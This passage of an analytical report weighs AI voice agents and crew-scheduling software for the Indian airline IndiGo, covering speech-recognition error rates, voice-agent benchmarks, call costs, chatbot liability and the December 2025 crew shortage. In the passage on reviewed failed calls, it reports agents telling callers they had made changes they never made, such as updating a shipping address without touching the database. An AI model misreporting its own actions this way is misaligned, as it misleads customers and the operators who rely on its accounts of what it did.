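| Public datasets (Pulikodan and colleagues) | Saaras v3 | 14.5% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| Farmers' queries (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | version not given | 28.7% | 46.5% | 35.8% |

Pulikodan and colleagues compared Saaras with their own model, trained on speech from the same collections as the test. That gave their model an advantage, but it doesn't explain why Saaras made nearly three times as many errors in Hindi as Sarvam Audio in the first test. Different recordings and stricter spelling rules probably explain much of the gap. The farmers' recordings date from June 2024 to February 2025, and the Sarvam model in that study may be old too.

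Sarvam is among the better suppliers for Indian languages, but a 5% error rate in Hindi is too optimistic for planning a help desk, because calls from a noisy departure hall may sound more like the farmers' recordings than a chat between two volunteers.

### Tests built from airline tasks

The τ-bench tests, from the American company Sierra, measure whether an agent completes a customer's request correctly, which accurate transcription alone doesn't guarantee. The airline part has 50 tasks, such as changing a flight, cancelling a booking or upgrading a seat. The agent receives the airline's rules and tools to search and alter a mock reservation database, while another language model plays the customer. Software then compares the database with the correct result, so an agent that explains the rules well but cancels the wrong ticket fails.

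Leading models complete about four-fifths of the airline tasks when they work in text. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% on 20 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host models, so its ranking is a poor guide to what the newest models can do. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original tasks. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but a difference of a few points in score still means little.

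Sarvam AI reports that its 105B model averaged 68.3% on τ²-bench, the second version of the test, but gives no separate score for airlines. As a rough comparison, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports averages across airline, retail and telecom tasks of 85% for GPT-5 and 54% for the older GPT-4.1. Sarvam's score is from before its November update.

Ray and colleagues turned the same tasks into phone calls. Their simulated customer interrupts, coughs and sometimes talks to somebody else in the room. The best voice model completed 48% of the airline tasks with clear American speech, and 40% with accents, noise and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 83% by text chat.

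In the retail tasks, adding a range of accents cut the score of xAI's model by 18 percentage points and that of Google's model by only one.

Two people then reviewed 91 failed calls. The most common problem was identifying the customer, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out. Some agents also reported changes they had not made. One told a caller it had updated a shipping address without sending any instruction to the database. Among calls that failed only under realistic conditions, logic errors were as common as transcription errors, so better speech recognition would fix only part of the problem.

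Those models date from December 2025 to February 2026, and voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, mainly because xAI released a voice model that reasons before it acts. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Phonic 1.1 first (82.8%), ahead of Gemini 4 Live (75.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 (74.5%). The best voice agents therefore perform almost as well as GPT-5 did in text.

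These scores combine airline, retail and telecom tasks, so they can differ a lot from a model's airline score. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 completed 63% of the airline tasks in May but 39.8% across all three fields, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The December figures also seem to come from the first version of the voice test, since older models have the same scores as in May. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing such results with those from version 2.0.

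Sarvam has no entry in that ranking, which covers models that take in and produce audio directly. Sierra can also test pipelines, but it had not published a comparison when it described the test. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* covers both designs, with 50 airline scenarios about rebooking, cancellations and vouchers. It reports that agents that completed more tasks tended to give callers a worse experience. For instance, an agent that reads back every detail makes fewer mistakes but makes the caller impatient.

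All the voice tests here are in English. Artificial Analysis includes a simulated caller with a strong Maharashtrian accent, but no published test measures how well any of these agents would rebook a passenger in Hindi or Tamil. IndiGo could build such a test by translating the 50 tasks and having its own employees play the customers.

In a newer test from the same family, an agent must collect one exact detail by phone, such as a name, a code or a date. It must get the detail right on a normal line, on a very noisy one, and from a caller whose speech is hard to follow. Many calls fail when the agent tries to identify the customer, so an airline should probably look at this result before the overall score.

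### Ixigo's surge and Air India's volume

AI at Ixigo, an Indian travel-booking company, handled about 150,000 calls between 1 and 9 December 2025, when IndiGo cancelled thousands of flights, according to the news site Storyboard18. The total appears to include calls that Ixigo made to warn customers, often before the airlines had sent official updates. Ixigo says its AI resolved more than 76% of that quarter's voice calls from start to finish.

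Ixigo would have struggled to find enough people to answer these calls. If each of the 150,000 calls had taken an employee six minutes, they would have taken 15,000 hours in total. An employee who spends 30 hours a week on calls would work about 39 of those hours in nine days, so Ixigo would have needed nearly 400 extra staff for just that period. The company said it answered nearly 97% of calls within two minutes even though requests for support doubled.

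Ixigo's customers may have been easier to help than IndiGo's. A booking company can report a flight's status and process a refund, and during the peak Ixigo also refunded its own fees. A passenger who calls the airline may want a seat on another flight. If none are left, a voice agent can only shorten the passenger's wait to find out.

During the 2023 Chennai floods, IndiGo closed almost 10,000 cases in an hour by sorting them and replying automatically, according to Salesforce. Like 6Eskai's containment rate, that figure may include cases where the problem wasn't solved, but a quick answer about a refund can save a passenger from calling again.

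Sarvam's connection limits could be an obstacle when calls surge. Sarvam AI warns that its live speech service may reject connections that open in a fast burst, even when the total is well below the customer's limit, and that it closes rejected connections rather than queuing them. A mass cancellation produces such a burst, so IndiGo would need a custom contract and a trial with thousands of simultaneous callers.

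Air India shows that an Indian airline can run an AI assistant at large volume. Its assistant, AI.g, handles about 40,000 queries a day on more than 1,300 subjects and has dealt with over 13 million conversations, according to Microsoft's *How Azure AI helped Air India reinvent customer service* (2026). IndiGo receives fewer than 23,000 phone calls a day on average. Microsoft does not separate written queries from spoken ones, so the case shows little about how well a voice agent copes with accents or background noise. About half of Air India's customers still prefer to deal with a person, and the airline lets them choose.

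### What the calls would cost

The older Salesforce figure of 685,000 calls a month is probably too low now, but it is a starting point. Salesforce doesn't give an average call length, so suppose that a call lasts four minutes, the agent speaks for half of it, and the language model replies ten times.

At Sarvam's Business prices, transcribing the call costs ₹1.52. Generating two minutes of speech, or about 1,800 characters, with Bulbul v3 costs ₹4.68. The ten replies from the 105B model cost about ₹0.39. The total is ₹6.59 a call, or ₹45 lakh a month, excluding tax, phone charges and the cost of engineers to connect the agent to IndiGo's systems.

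More than two-thirds of the bill is for the voice. If the agent spoke 1,000 characters per minute of the call, as in SpiceJet's forecasts, the monthly cost would rise to ₹84 lakh. Sarvam's cheaper voice, Bulbul v4 Flash, would bring it down to about ₹35 lakh on the Growth plan. The language model is such a small part of the bill that the end of its introductory price should make little difference.

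IndiGo has not published what its human agents cost. This estimate assumes that each costs ₹40,000 a month, including overheads, and spends 120 hours a month on calls and follow-up notes. If a call takes four minutes and the notes take two, each call costs about ₹33, and the month's calls cost ₹2.28 crore. Handling them would take about 570 agents, which is plausible because Salesforce counted 1,280 across calls, emails and social media.

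In the table, the voice agent answers every call first, and an employee then deals in full with each one it can't resolve.

| Share of calls the voice agent resolves | Voice agent (₹ lakh) | Employees (₹ lakh) | Monthly total (₹ lakh) | Saving (₹ lakh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voice agent | 0 | 228 | 228 | – |
| 20% | 45 | 183 | 228 | about 0 |
| 50% | 45 | 114 | 159 | 69 |
| 76%, as at Ixigo | 45 | 55 | 100 | 128 |
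| 90% | 45 | 23 | 68 | 160 |

The agent has to resolve about a fifth of the calls to pay for itself. At Ixigo's rate, IndiGo would save about ₹15 crore a year, which is small for an airline that takes in roughly that much revenue every 90 minutes. Shorter queues are a better reason to use a voice agent, especially since handling a sudden extra day's worth of calls would cost only about ₹1.5 lakh.

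Wrong answers could cancel most of the saving. If the agent resolved 76% of calls but gave a harmful answer in 2% of those, about 10,400 passengers a month would be affected. At ₹1,000 each in refunds and repairs, these errors would cost ₹1.04 crore, compared with a saving of ₹1.28 crore. Employees make mistakes too, so only the errors the agent makes beyond theirs reduce the saving, and IndiGo would need to measure both error rates to calculate it.

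### Who pays for a wrong answer

The best-known ruling on an airline's chatbot comes from Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to the page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

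In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held Air Canada liable to a passenger for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed the passenger a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that the passenger reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It also saw no reason why a passenger should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees.

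The decision does not bind courts in Canada or India, but its reasoning would apply more strongly to a phone call. A caller sees no link to the official policy, so relying on the answer is more reasonable. The caller may also find the mistake harder to prove, because the airline usually holds the only recording of the call, whereas Moffatt had a screenshot.

India has no equally prominent ruling on an airline's chatbot, but its general law leads to a similar result. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 lets customers claim for deficient service, including negligence that causes them a loss. The Act also covers some false spoken statements. A passenger would normally claim against IndiGo, which sold the ticket, and IndiGo could then try to recover the money from Sarvam under their contract.

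Sarvam would be unwise to accept that risk without a limit. The aviation regulator's long-standing rules entitle passengers to a refund or another flight after a cancellation. If the airline gave too little notice, it may also owe them up to ₹10,000 in compensation, depending on the fare and the length of the flight. Sarvam would have to handle about 1,500 calls to earn ₹10,000.

The compensation rules are also difficult for a voice agent. An airline owes nothing extra for a cancellation whose cause was outside its control, such as bad weather, so the correct answer depends on why it cancelled the flight. If the operations staff have not yet recorded a reason, the agent should say it doesn't know. Once they have, ordinary software can apply the rules and calculate the amount, and the language model only has to explain the result to the passenger.

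## Flight disruption and crew scheduling

IndiGo and Sarvam have said less about airline operations than about customer service or staff productivity, and have announced no joint product for scheduling crews or recovering from disruption. But IndiGo clearly has a problem in this area. In December 2025 it ran short of pilots who could legally fly its timetable and cancelled more than 2,500 flights in three days.

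### The new limits on pilots' hours

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), limits pilots' working hours so that they don't fly tired. It announced stricter limits in January 2024 and at first gave airlines less than five months to comply, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Airline operators to comply with revised regulations by 1st June 2024*. The limits took effect in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025, according to civil aviation minister Naidu's *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*.

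An undated draft of the rules, DGCA's *Duty Period, Flight Duty Period, Flight Time Limitations and Prescribed Rest Periods*, contains these limits for a crew of two pilots:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Daytime duty | 11 hours with six landings, rising to 13 hours with one or two |
| Duty that touches midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 hours with two landings |
| Rest before a flight | 12 hours, or the length of the previous duty if that is longer |
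| Weekly rest | 48 hours including two nights, or 60 hours after more than three night duties in a week |

The two-landing night limit was a big change, because pilots could previously make up to six landings in a night duty. A crew that flew four short evening flights and finished at half past midnight would now exceed the limit if it covers the whole duty, as the draft's table implies. IndiGo would then need two crews for those flights or an earlier timetable.

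The draft also tells airlines to leave an "adequate buffer margin" below the limits when they plan rosters.

### How IndiGo ran out of crew

IndiGo's chief operating officer told the DGCA in December 2024 that the stricter rules would require about 3% more crew, according to *IndiGo scaled up ops but pilot count dipped* (Tripathi, 2025). But IndiGo's pilot count fell by 7%, from 5,463 in March 2025 to 5,085 in December, and the DGCA approved 6% more IndiGo flights for the winter. Together, the extra flights and the stricter rules would have raised the need for pilots by about 9%. IndiGo may have had pilots to spare in March, so the actual shortage was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

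The crew shortage was visible a month before the crisis. IndiGo cancelled 1,232 flights in November and blamed 755 of those cancellations on crew shortages under the new rules, according to Asia News Network's *IndiGo disruptions* (2025). Those 755 cancellations averaged about 25 a day. By early December the airline was cancelling 170 to 200 flights a day, News On AIR (2025) reported. It cancelled more than 550 flights on 4 December, and on 5 December it operated only 706 flights, about a third of its normal schedule.

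| Period | IndiGo flights cancelled | Passengers affected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,232 | not published |
| 3–5 December 2025 | 2,507 | 364,933 |
| All of December 2025 | 5,689 | 902,384 |

The passenger figures come from ministers' answers to Parliament, reported in The Wire's *IndiGo and Air India hold 91 of domestic aviation market* and Deccan Chronicle's *96 lakh passengers affected due to 6890 flight cancellations in Dec 2025*. The three-day figure probably leaves out people whose flights were only delayed. It averages 146 passengers per cancelled flight. If it also covered the 1,852 flights IndiGo delayed in those three days, the average would be 84 per flight, less than half the seats on most of the airline's aircraft.

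Counts of cancellations for the first nine days of December also differ. Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* gives about 4,500, while Tripathi gives more than 5,500. The lower figure fits better with the ministry's total for the month, since the higher one would leave fewer than 200 cancellations for the remaining 22 days.

IndiGo's explanation changed during the crisis. The Week's *IndiGo says ops to be fully normal by Feb 10* (2025) reported that on 4 December the airline told the DGCA the main causes were misjudgment and gaps in its planning for the new rules. The Wire's *Indigo Tells DGCA it is Unable to 'Pinpoint Exact Cause' For Disruptions* (2025) reported that four days later it said it was "realistically not possible" to identify the exact cause. It blamed a combination of minor technical faults, the winter timetable change, bad weather, congestion and the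 new rules. By then the DGCA had sent formal notices to the chief executive and chief operating officer, which may explain the more guarded reply.

The airline also told the regulator that it had deliberately "rebooted" its network on 5 December. It cancelled many flights that day to move crews and aircraft back to where it needed them.

A lack of spare crew helps to explain how a small shortage of pilots could ground most of the airline. IndiGo said it was short of 65 Airbus A320 captains, according to The Pioneer's *IndiGo has adequate pilots after February 10*. That is about 3% of the 2,280 Airbus captains it expected to need in February. When a flight runs late, its pilots can run out of legal hours, and with no one to replace them, the next flight has no crew. The aircraft then stays in the wrong city, and so do the pilots who were waiting to fly it later.

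### The regulator's findings

A DGCA inquiry blamed IndiGo's planning more than outside events. It found that the airline had over-optimised its operations and prepared badly for the new rules, and that its management and software had weaknesses (Sharma, 2026, *IndiGo flight disruptions*). IndiGo had designed rosters to keep crews on duty for as long as possible, which left little time to recover from delays. It also relied heavily on moving crews as passengers and on swapping aircraft between flights.

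The DGCA fined IndiGo ₹22.2 crore, roughly what the airline earns in two hours. Of this, ₹1.8 crore was a single penalty for several violations. The other ₹20.4 crore was a charge of ₹30 lakh (₹3 million) a day for 68 days, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). The DGCA had exempted IndiGo from two of the rules for the same 68 days, from 5 December to 10 February, to help it recover. Live From Lounge's *IndiGo confirms it is in compliance with the Indian FDTL Guidelines* reproduces the notice, which identifies the two rules by paragraph number. In the draft, those paragraphs define night duty and set the limit of two landings, so the night rules were probably the hardest for IndiGo to meet.

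The airline also had to pledge a bank guarantee of ₹50 crore, which the DGCA releases in stages as it verifies reforms. Of this, ₹15 crore is tied to digital systems and resilience and another ₹15 crore to staffing, rosters and fatigue management, according to Infrastructure Today's *DGCA Fines IndiGo ₹222 Million, Warns Management Over December Flight Disruptions*.

The DGCA ordered IndiGo to remove the head of its operations control centre from operational duties, but only cautioned the chief executive, Pieter Elbers. Willie Walsh has since replaced Elbers, and it is unclear how much the cancellations contributed to the change.

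By January IndiGo said it would have 2,400 Airbus captains in February, 120 more than it needed. Mathrubhumi reported that the airline's crew buffer had risen from zero in December to about 3%.

### Choosing crews by calculation

Crew scheduling is a well-studied optimisation problem. The airline lists duties that a crew could legally work, estimates the cost of each, and looks for the cheapest set that covers every flight. *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases* (2020) uses the set-covering version of the problem. In its simplest form, this is:

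minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every flight i, where each xⱼ is 0 or 1

Here cⱼ is the cost of duty j, and xⱼ is 1 if the airline uses that duty. aᵢⱼ is 1 if duty j includes flight i and 0 if it doesn't, so the second line requires every flight to be in at least one chosen duty. If two duties cover the same flight, one crew travels as passengers, which airlines call deadheading. Air France's version allows exactly one crew per flight and counts wages and hotel nights as costs, according to *Aircraft routing and crew pairing* (2017).

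This example has four flights and crews who live in Delhi. Flight 1 goes from Delhi to Pune on Monday evening, and flight 2 returns later that evening. Flight 3 goes to Pune late on Tuesday morning, and flight 4 returns in the afternoon. The costs are invented and are in thousands of rupees.

| Duty | What the crew does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Flights 1 and 2 | 50 |
| B | Flights 3 and 4 | 50 |
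| C | Flights 1 and 2, 11 hours' rest at home, then flights 3 and 4 | 80 |
| D | Flight 1, a night at a hotel in Pune, then flight 4 | 70 |

The four conditions are:

- Flight 1: A + C + D ≥ 1
- Flight 2: A + C ≥ 1
- Flight 3: B + C ≥ 1
- Flight 4: B + C + D ≥ 1

Duty C covers all the flights for 80, while A and B together cost 100. Any plan that includes D must still cover flights 2 and 3, which brings the cost to at least 150. The cheapest plan is therefore C alone, which uses one crew.

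Suppose the regulator raises the minimum rest from 10 hours to 12. Duty C becomes illegal, and the best plan is A and B, which costs 25% more and needs a second crew. Without one, the airline must cancel two of the four flights. If each cancellation costs 300 in refunds, compensation and lost goodwill, the total rises from 100 to 650 (50 for the remaining duty and 600 for the cancellations).

A standby crew would prevent this loss. If it costs an extra 20 a day, it pays for itself if the airline would otherwise make such cancellations on more than about one day in 27. But a solver that minimises only a normal day's costs will never include a crew that sits idle. The DGCA's finding of over-optimisation seems to describe the same mistake on a much larger scale. IndiGo could correct it by including the cost of likely disruptions in the calculation, or by requiring a minimum number of standby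 crews.

Four duties are easy to compare by hand, but a real airline has far too many to list. Solvers usually start with a few and add others only when they might lower the cost, a method called column generation. In the example, a solver that started with A and B could price each flight at 25. Duty C costs 80 but covers flights worth 100, so the solver adds it. Duty D costs 70 but covers flights worth only 50, so the solver leaves it out for now. The solver recalculates the prices after each addition and stops when no remaining duty is worth adding. It may then need to search further, because the best answer at that stage can include half of one duty and half of another.

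*Beyond Decoupled Decisions* (2026) tests whether machine learning can speed up this method, using real monthly airline schedules of 1,013 to 7,766 flights. IndiGo operates about 66,000 flights a month, but it can divide the problem by planning separately for pilots who fly different types of aircraft. According to *HeuriGym* (2025), commercial systems can handle tens of thousands of flights a month, so the size of IndiGo's schedule doesn't rule out this approach.

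### A system with measured results

Airlines call delays, cancellations and other disruptions to the schedule irregular operations. Recovering from them is harder than planning because controllers have minutes rather than weeks, and the crews and aircraft are already spread across the network. Airlines usually repair the aircraft schedule first, then find crews and then rebook passengers, according to *Large-Scale Airline Crew Recovery Using Mixed-Integer Optimization and Supervised Machine Learning*. The order matters because the cheapest aircraft plan may need a crew that has reached its legal limit on working hours.

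*Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, Duque and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Google and the Lufthansa Group that considers aircraft, passengers and crews together. For each flight, the system considers different departure times and aircraft types, as well as cancellation. Separate solvers then work out the effects on aircraft, passengers and crews, and a coordinating program adjusts the costs until their answers are compatible. The system can always find a solution because it has the option of cancelling every remaining flight.

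The Lufthansa subsidiary SWISS uses the system every day. It saved the airline CHF 8.5 million in fuel, landing, parking and handling costs between January 2022 and January 2025, or about CHF 8,200 per day of use. Controllers accepted 222,714 of its suggested changes, 26% of all the changes they made.

The savings came from a part of the system that assigns aircraft more efficiently after the immediate disruption is over. Much of the gain comes from putting the most fuel-efficient aircraft on the right flights. This is useful, but it is weak evidence of how the system would cope if an airline ran out of pilots. Davies and colleagues also work for Google and the two airlines, and they measured savings against the plan before each change. Controllers might have made some of these improvements anyway, though they had little time to do so before the system arrived.

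There is much less evidence on disruption recovery itself. Shortly before the passenger part of the system went into service in February 2025, a long-haul aircraft needed unexpected maintenance. The solver's plan was more than $200,000 cheaper than that of a controller with over ten years' experience. This was a single case, and the system itself produced the cost estimate.

GE Aerospace says three major US airlines use its recovery solver, but it gave no measured results (CAPA, *GE Aerospace staff data scientist*, 2026).

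### Where a language model could help

All of these systems can choose crews without a language model. A solver can compare millions of combinations and, given enough time, prove that no cheaper legal plan exists. A language model cannot guarantee this, but it can handle the related messages and conversations.

*Disturbance aware closed loop rescheduling* describes an arrangement for airport ground operations in which a language model turns reports of problems into structured data and a separate scheduling program makes the new plan. In crew scheduling, a captain in Patna might send a voice message that the flight has landed late and that one of the cabin crew is ill. A language model could identify the flight, the crew member and the new arrival time, and enter them in the form that the scheduling program needs.

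If the solver found three possible plans, the model could explain them to a controller. One might cancel a flight to Patna but protect 80 connecting passengers, while another might keep the flight and delay four others. The controller could then ask what would happen if a spare crew in Kolkata became available, and the model would run the solver again with that change. 6Eskai already answers employees' questions about the control centre's work, but IndiGo has not said whether it can run a solver.

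Sarvam's voice agents could also deliver new assignments to crew and record who accepted them. If each of the 550 flights IndiGo cancelled on 4 December had a crew of six, the airline had about 3,300 crew assignments to change in one day, on top of a surge of calls from passengers. The agents' range of languages would probably help ground staff more than pilots, who already use English at work. Agents could also rebook passengers, but only after the airline had decided which flights would operate.

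The closest tests of language models come from related tasks rather than airline control centres. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) tested systems that repair travel plans after something becomes unavailable. It used 500 cases, of which 375 had a possible repair and 125 did not. One method combined a language model with a solver called Z3. Its results depended heavily on which language model it used:

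| Language model used with Z3 | Possible repairs completed | Impossible cases correctly refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0% | 100% | 3.9 seconds |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 88.5% | 98.4% | 3.3 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.1% | 68.0% | 2.0 seconds |

The version with DeepSeek failed to correctly refuse 40 of the 125 impossible cases. At an airline, a system that can't recognise an impossible request might offer passengers a connection they couldn't make. IPyHOPPER, a planning program that used no language model, almost matched the overall success of the best combination and took about two seconds. The language model therefore added little accuracy in this test. It may be more useful when the information arrives as a voice message or a badly written email.

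*Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) tested a riskier use: having language models write the optimisation problem themselves. One task was to schedule aircraft landings with a safe separation between them. DeepSeek left out half the required constraints in some attempts, while Llama 3.1 sometimes misapplied or reversed the separation rules. GPT-5 found the best schedule every time, even though it only partly enforced the separation rules in some early attempts. A correct answer to one problem therefore doesn't prove the model has included every rule. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

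A missing rule is dangerous because the solver can still return a plausible answer. In the four-flight example, if the language model omitted the 12-hour rest rule, the solver would choose duty C again. The plan would look 20% cheaper than the legal one, but the crew would not have had enough rest.

### What would limit its use

Ordinary software should check every crew change against the rules. At SWISS, a separate program checks whether a crew can legally work each proposed sequence of flights, and the airline can update that program without rebuilding the solver. When the regulator changes a rule, a language model could help write the new checks. Engineers could test the code on old rosters with known violations before using it.

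Out-of-date information may be a bigger obstacle. Airlines keep crew, maintenance and booking records in separate databases, which can contradict one another during a disruption. Davies and colleagues report that about 20 developers spent four years preparing the data and user interfaces, while five built the solvers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly says that assistants for flight operations need connections to flight databases, weather reports and systems that allocate landing slots. IndiGo would have to do much of this work whether or not it used Sarvam's models.

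Controllers would also need to approve important changes, because they know things that the databases may not contain, such as that a repair is likely to take longer than the engineers first estimated. At SWISS, controllers can alter a proposed plan for such reasons. But a controller with 200 urgent changes to approve might accept them without reading them. IndiGo could let software make simple changes automatically and have controllers review only those that affect several flights or bring a crew close to its legal limits.

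Even contacting crew carries a safety risk. The DGCA defines rest as continuous and uninterrupted, so an agent that rings a sleeping pilot about tomorrow's flight could interrupt the rest the pilot legally needs before flying it. The agent should check each person's rest period before calling. An airline also may not ask a pilot to fly if it suspects that fatigue could affect safety, and the pilot must not fly in that condition. An agent should therefore record a pilot's refusal and pass it to a person rather than try to persuade the pilot.

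### Whether better software could have prevented the December failure

IndiGo could have used planning software to identify the shortage well before December, because it knew the new rules, its winter timetable and how many pilots it had. It may have done so, since it had forecast a need for more crew a year earlier. It had a further warning in November, when it cancelled 755 flights for crew-related reasons.

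Software could not have supplied the missing captains. IndiGo had to recruit captains, train first officers for promotion or cut its timetable, and only the cut could be made quickly. If a 3% shortage of captains had required a 3% cut in flights, IndiGo would have removed about 66 flights a day, or nearly 2,000 in a month. The cut might have needed to be larger, because the new rules affected night flights most. But passengers would have had notice, and the airline would probably have avoided most of its 5,689 cancellations in December.

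Once the disruption began, better recovery software might have helped IndiGo cancel fewer flights by finding legal crew swaps that controllers missed, or choose cancellations that left crews and aircraft in the right cities for the next morning. The inquiry's criticism of IndiGo's software makes this plausible, as does Neetan Chopra's complaint about airlines' old crew and disruption systems. But in its published findings, the DGCA doesn't identify which system failed or how many cancellations it caused.

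A language model would have helped mainly with communication. IndiGo could have used one to notify crews and passengers of changes sooner, which matters to passengers deciding whether to leave for the airport. The model would have had little effect on how many flights IndiGo could operate with the pilots it had.
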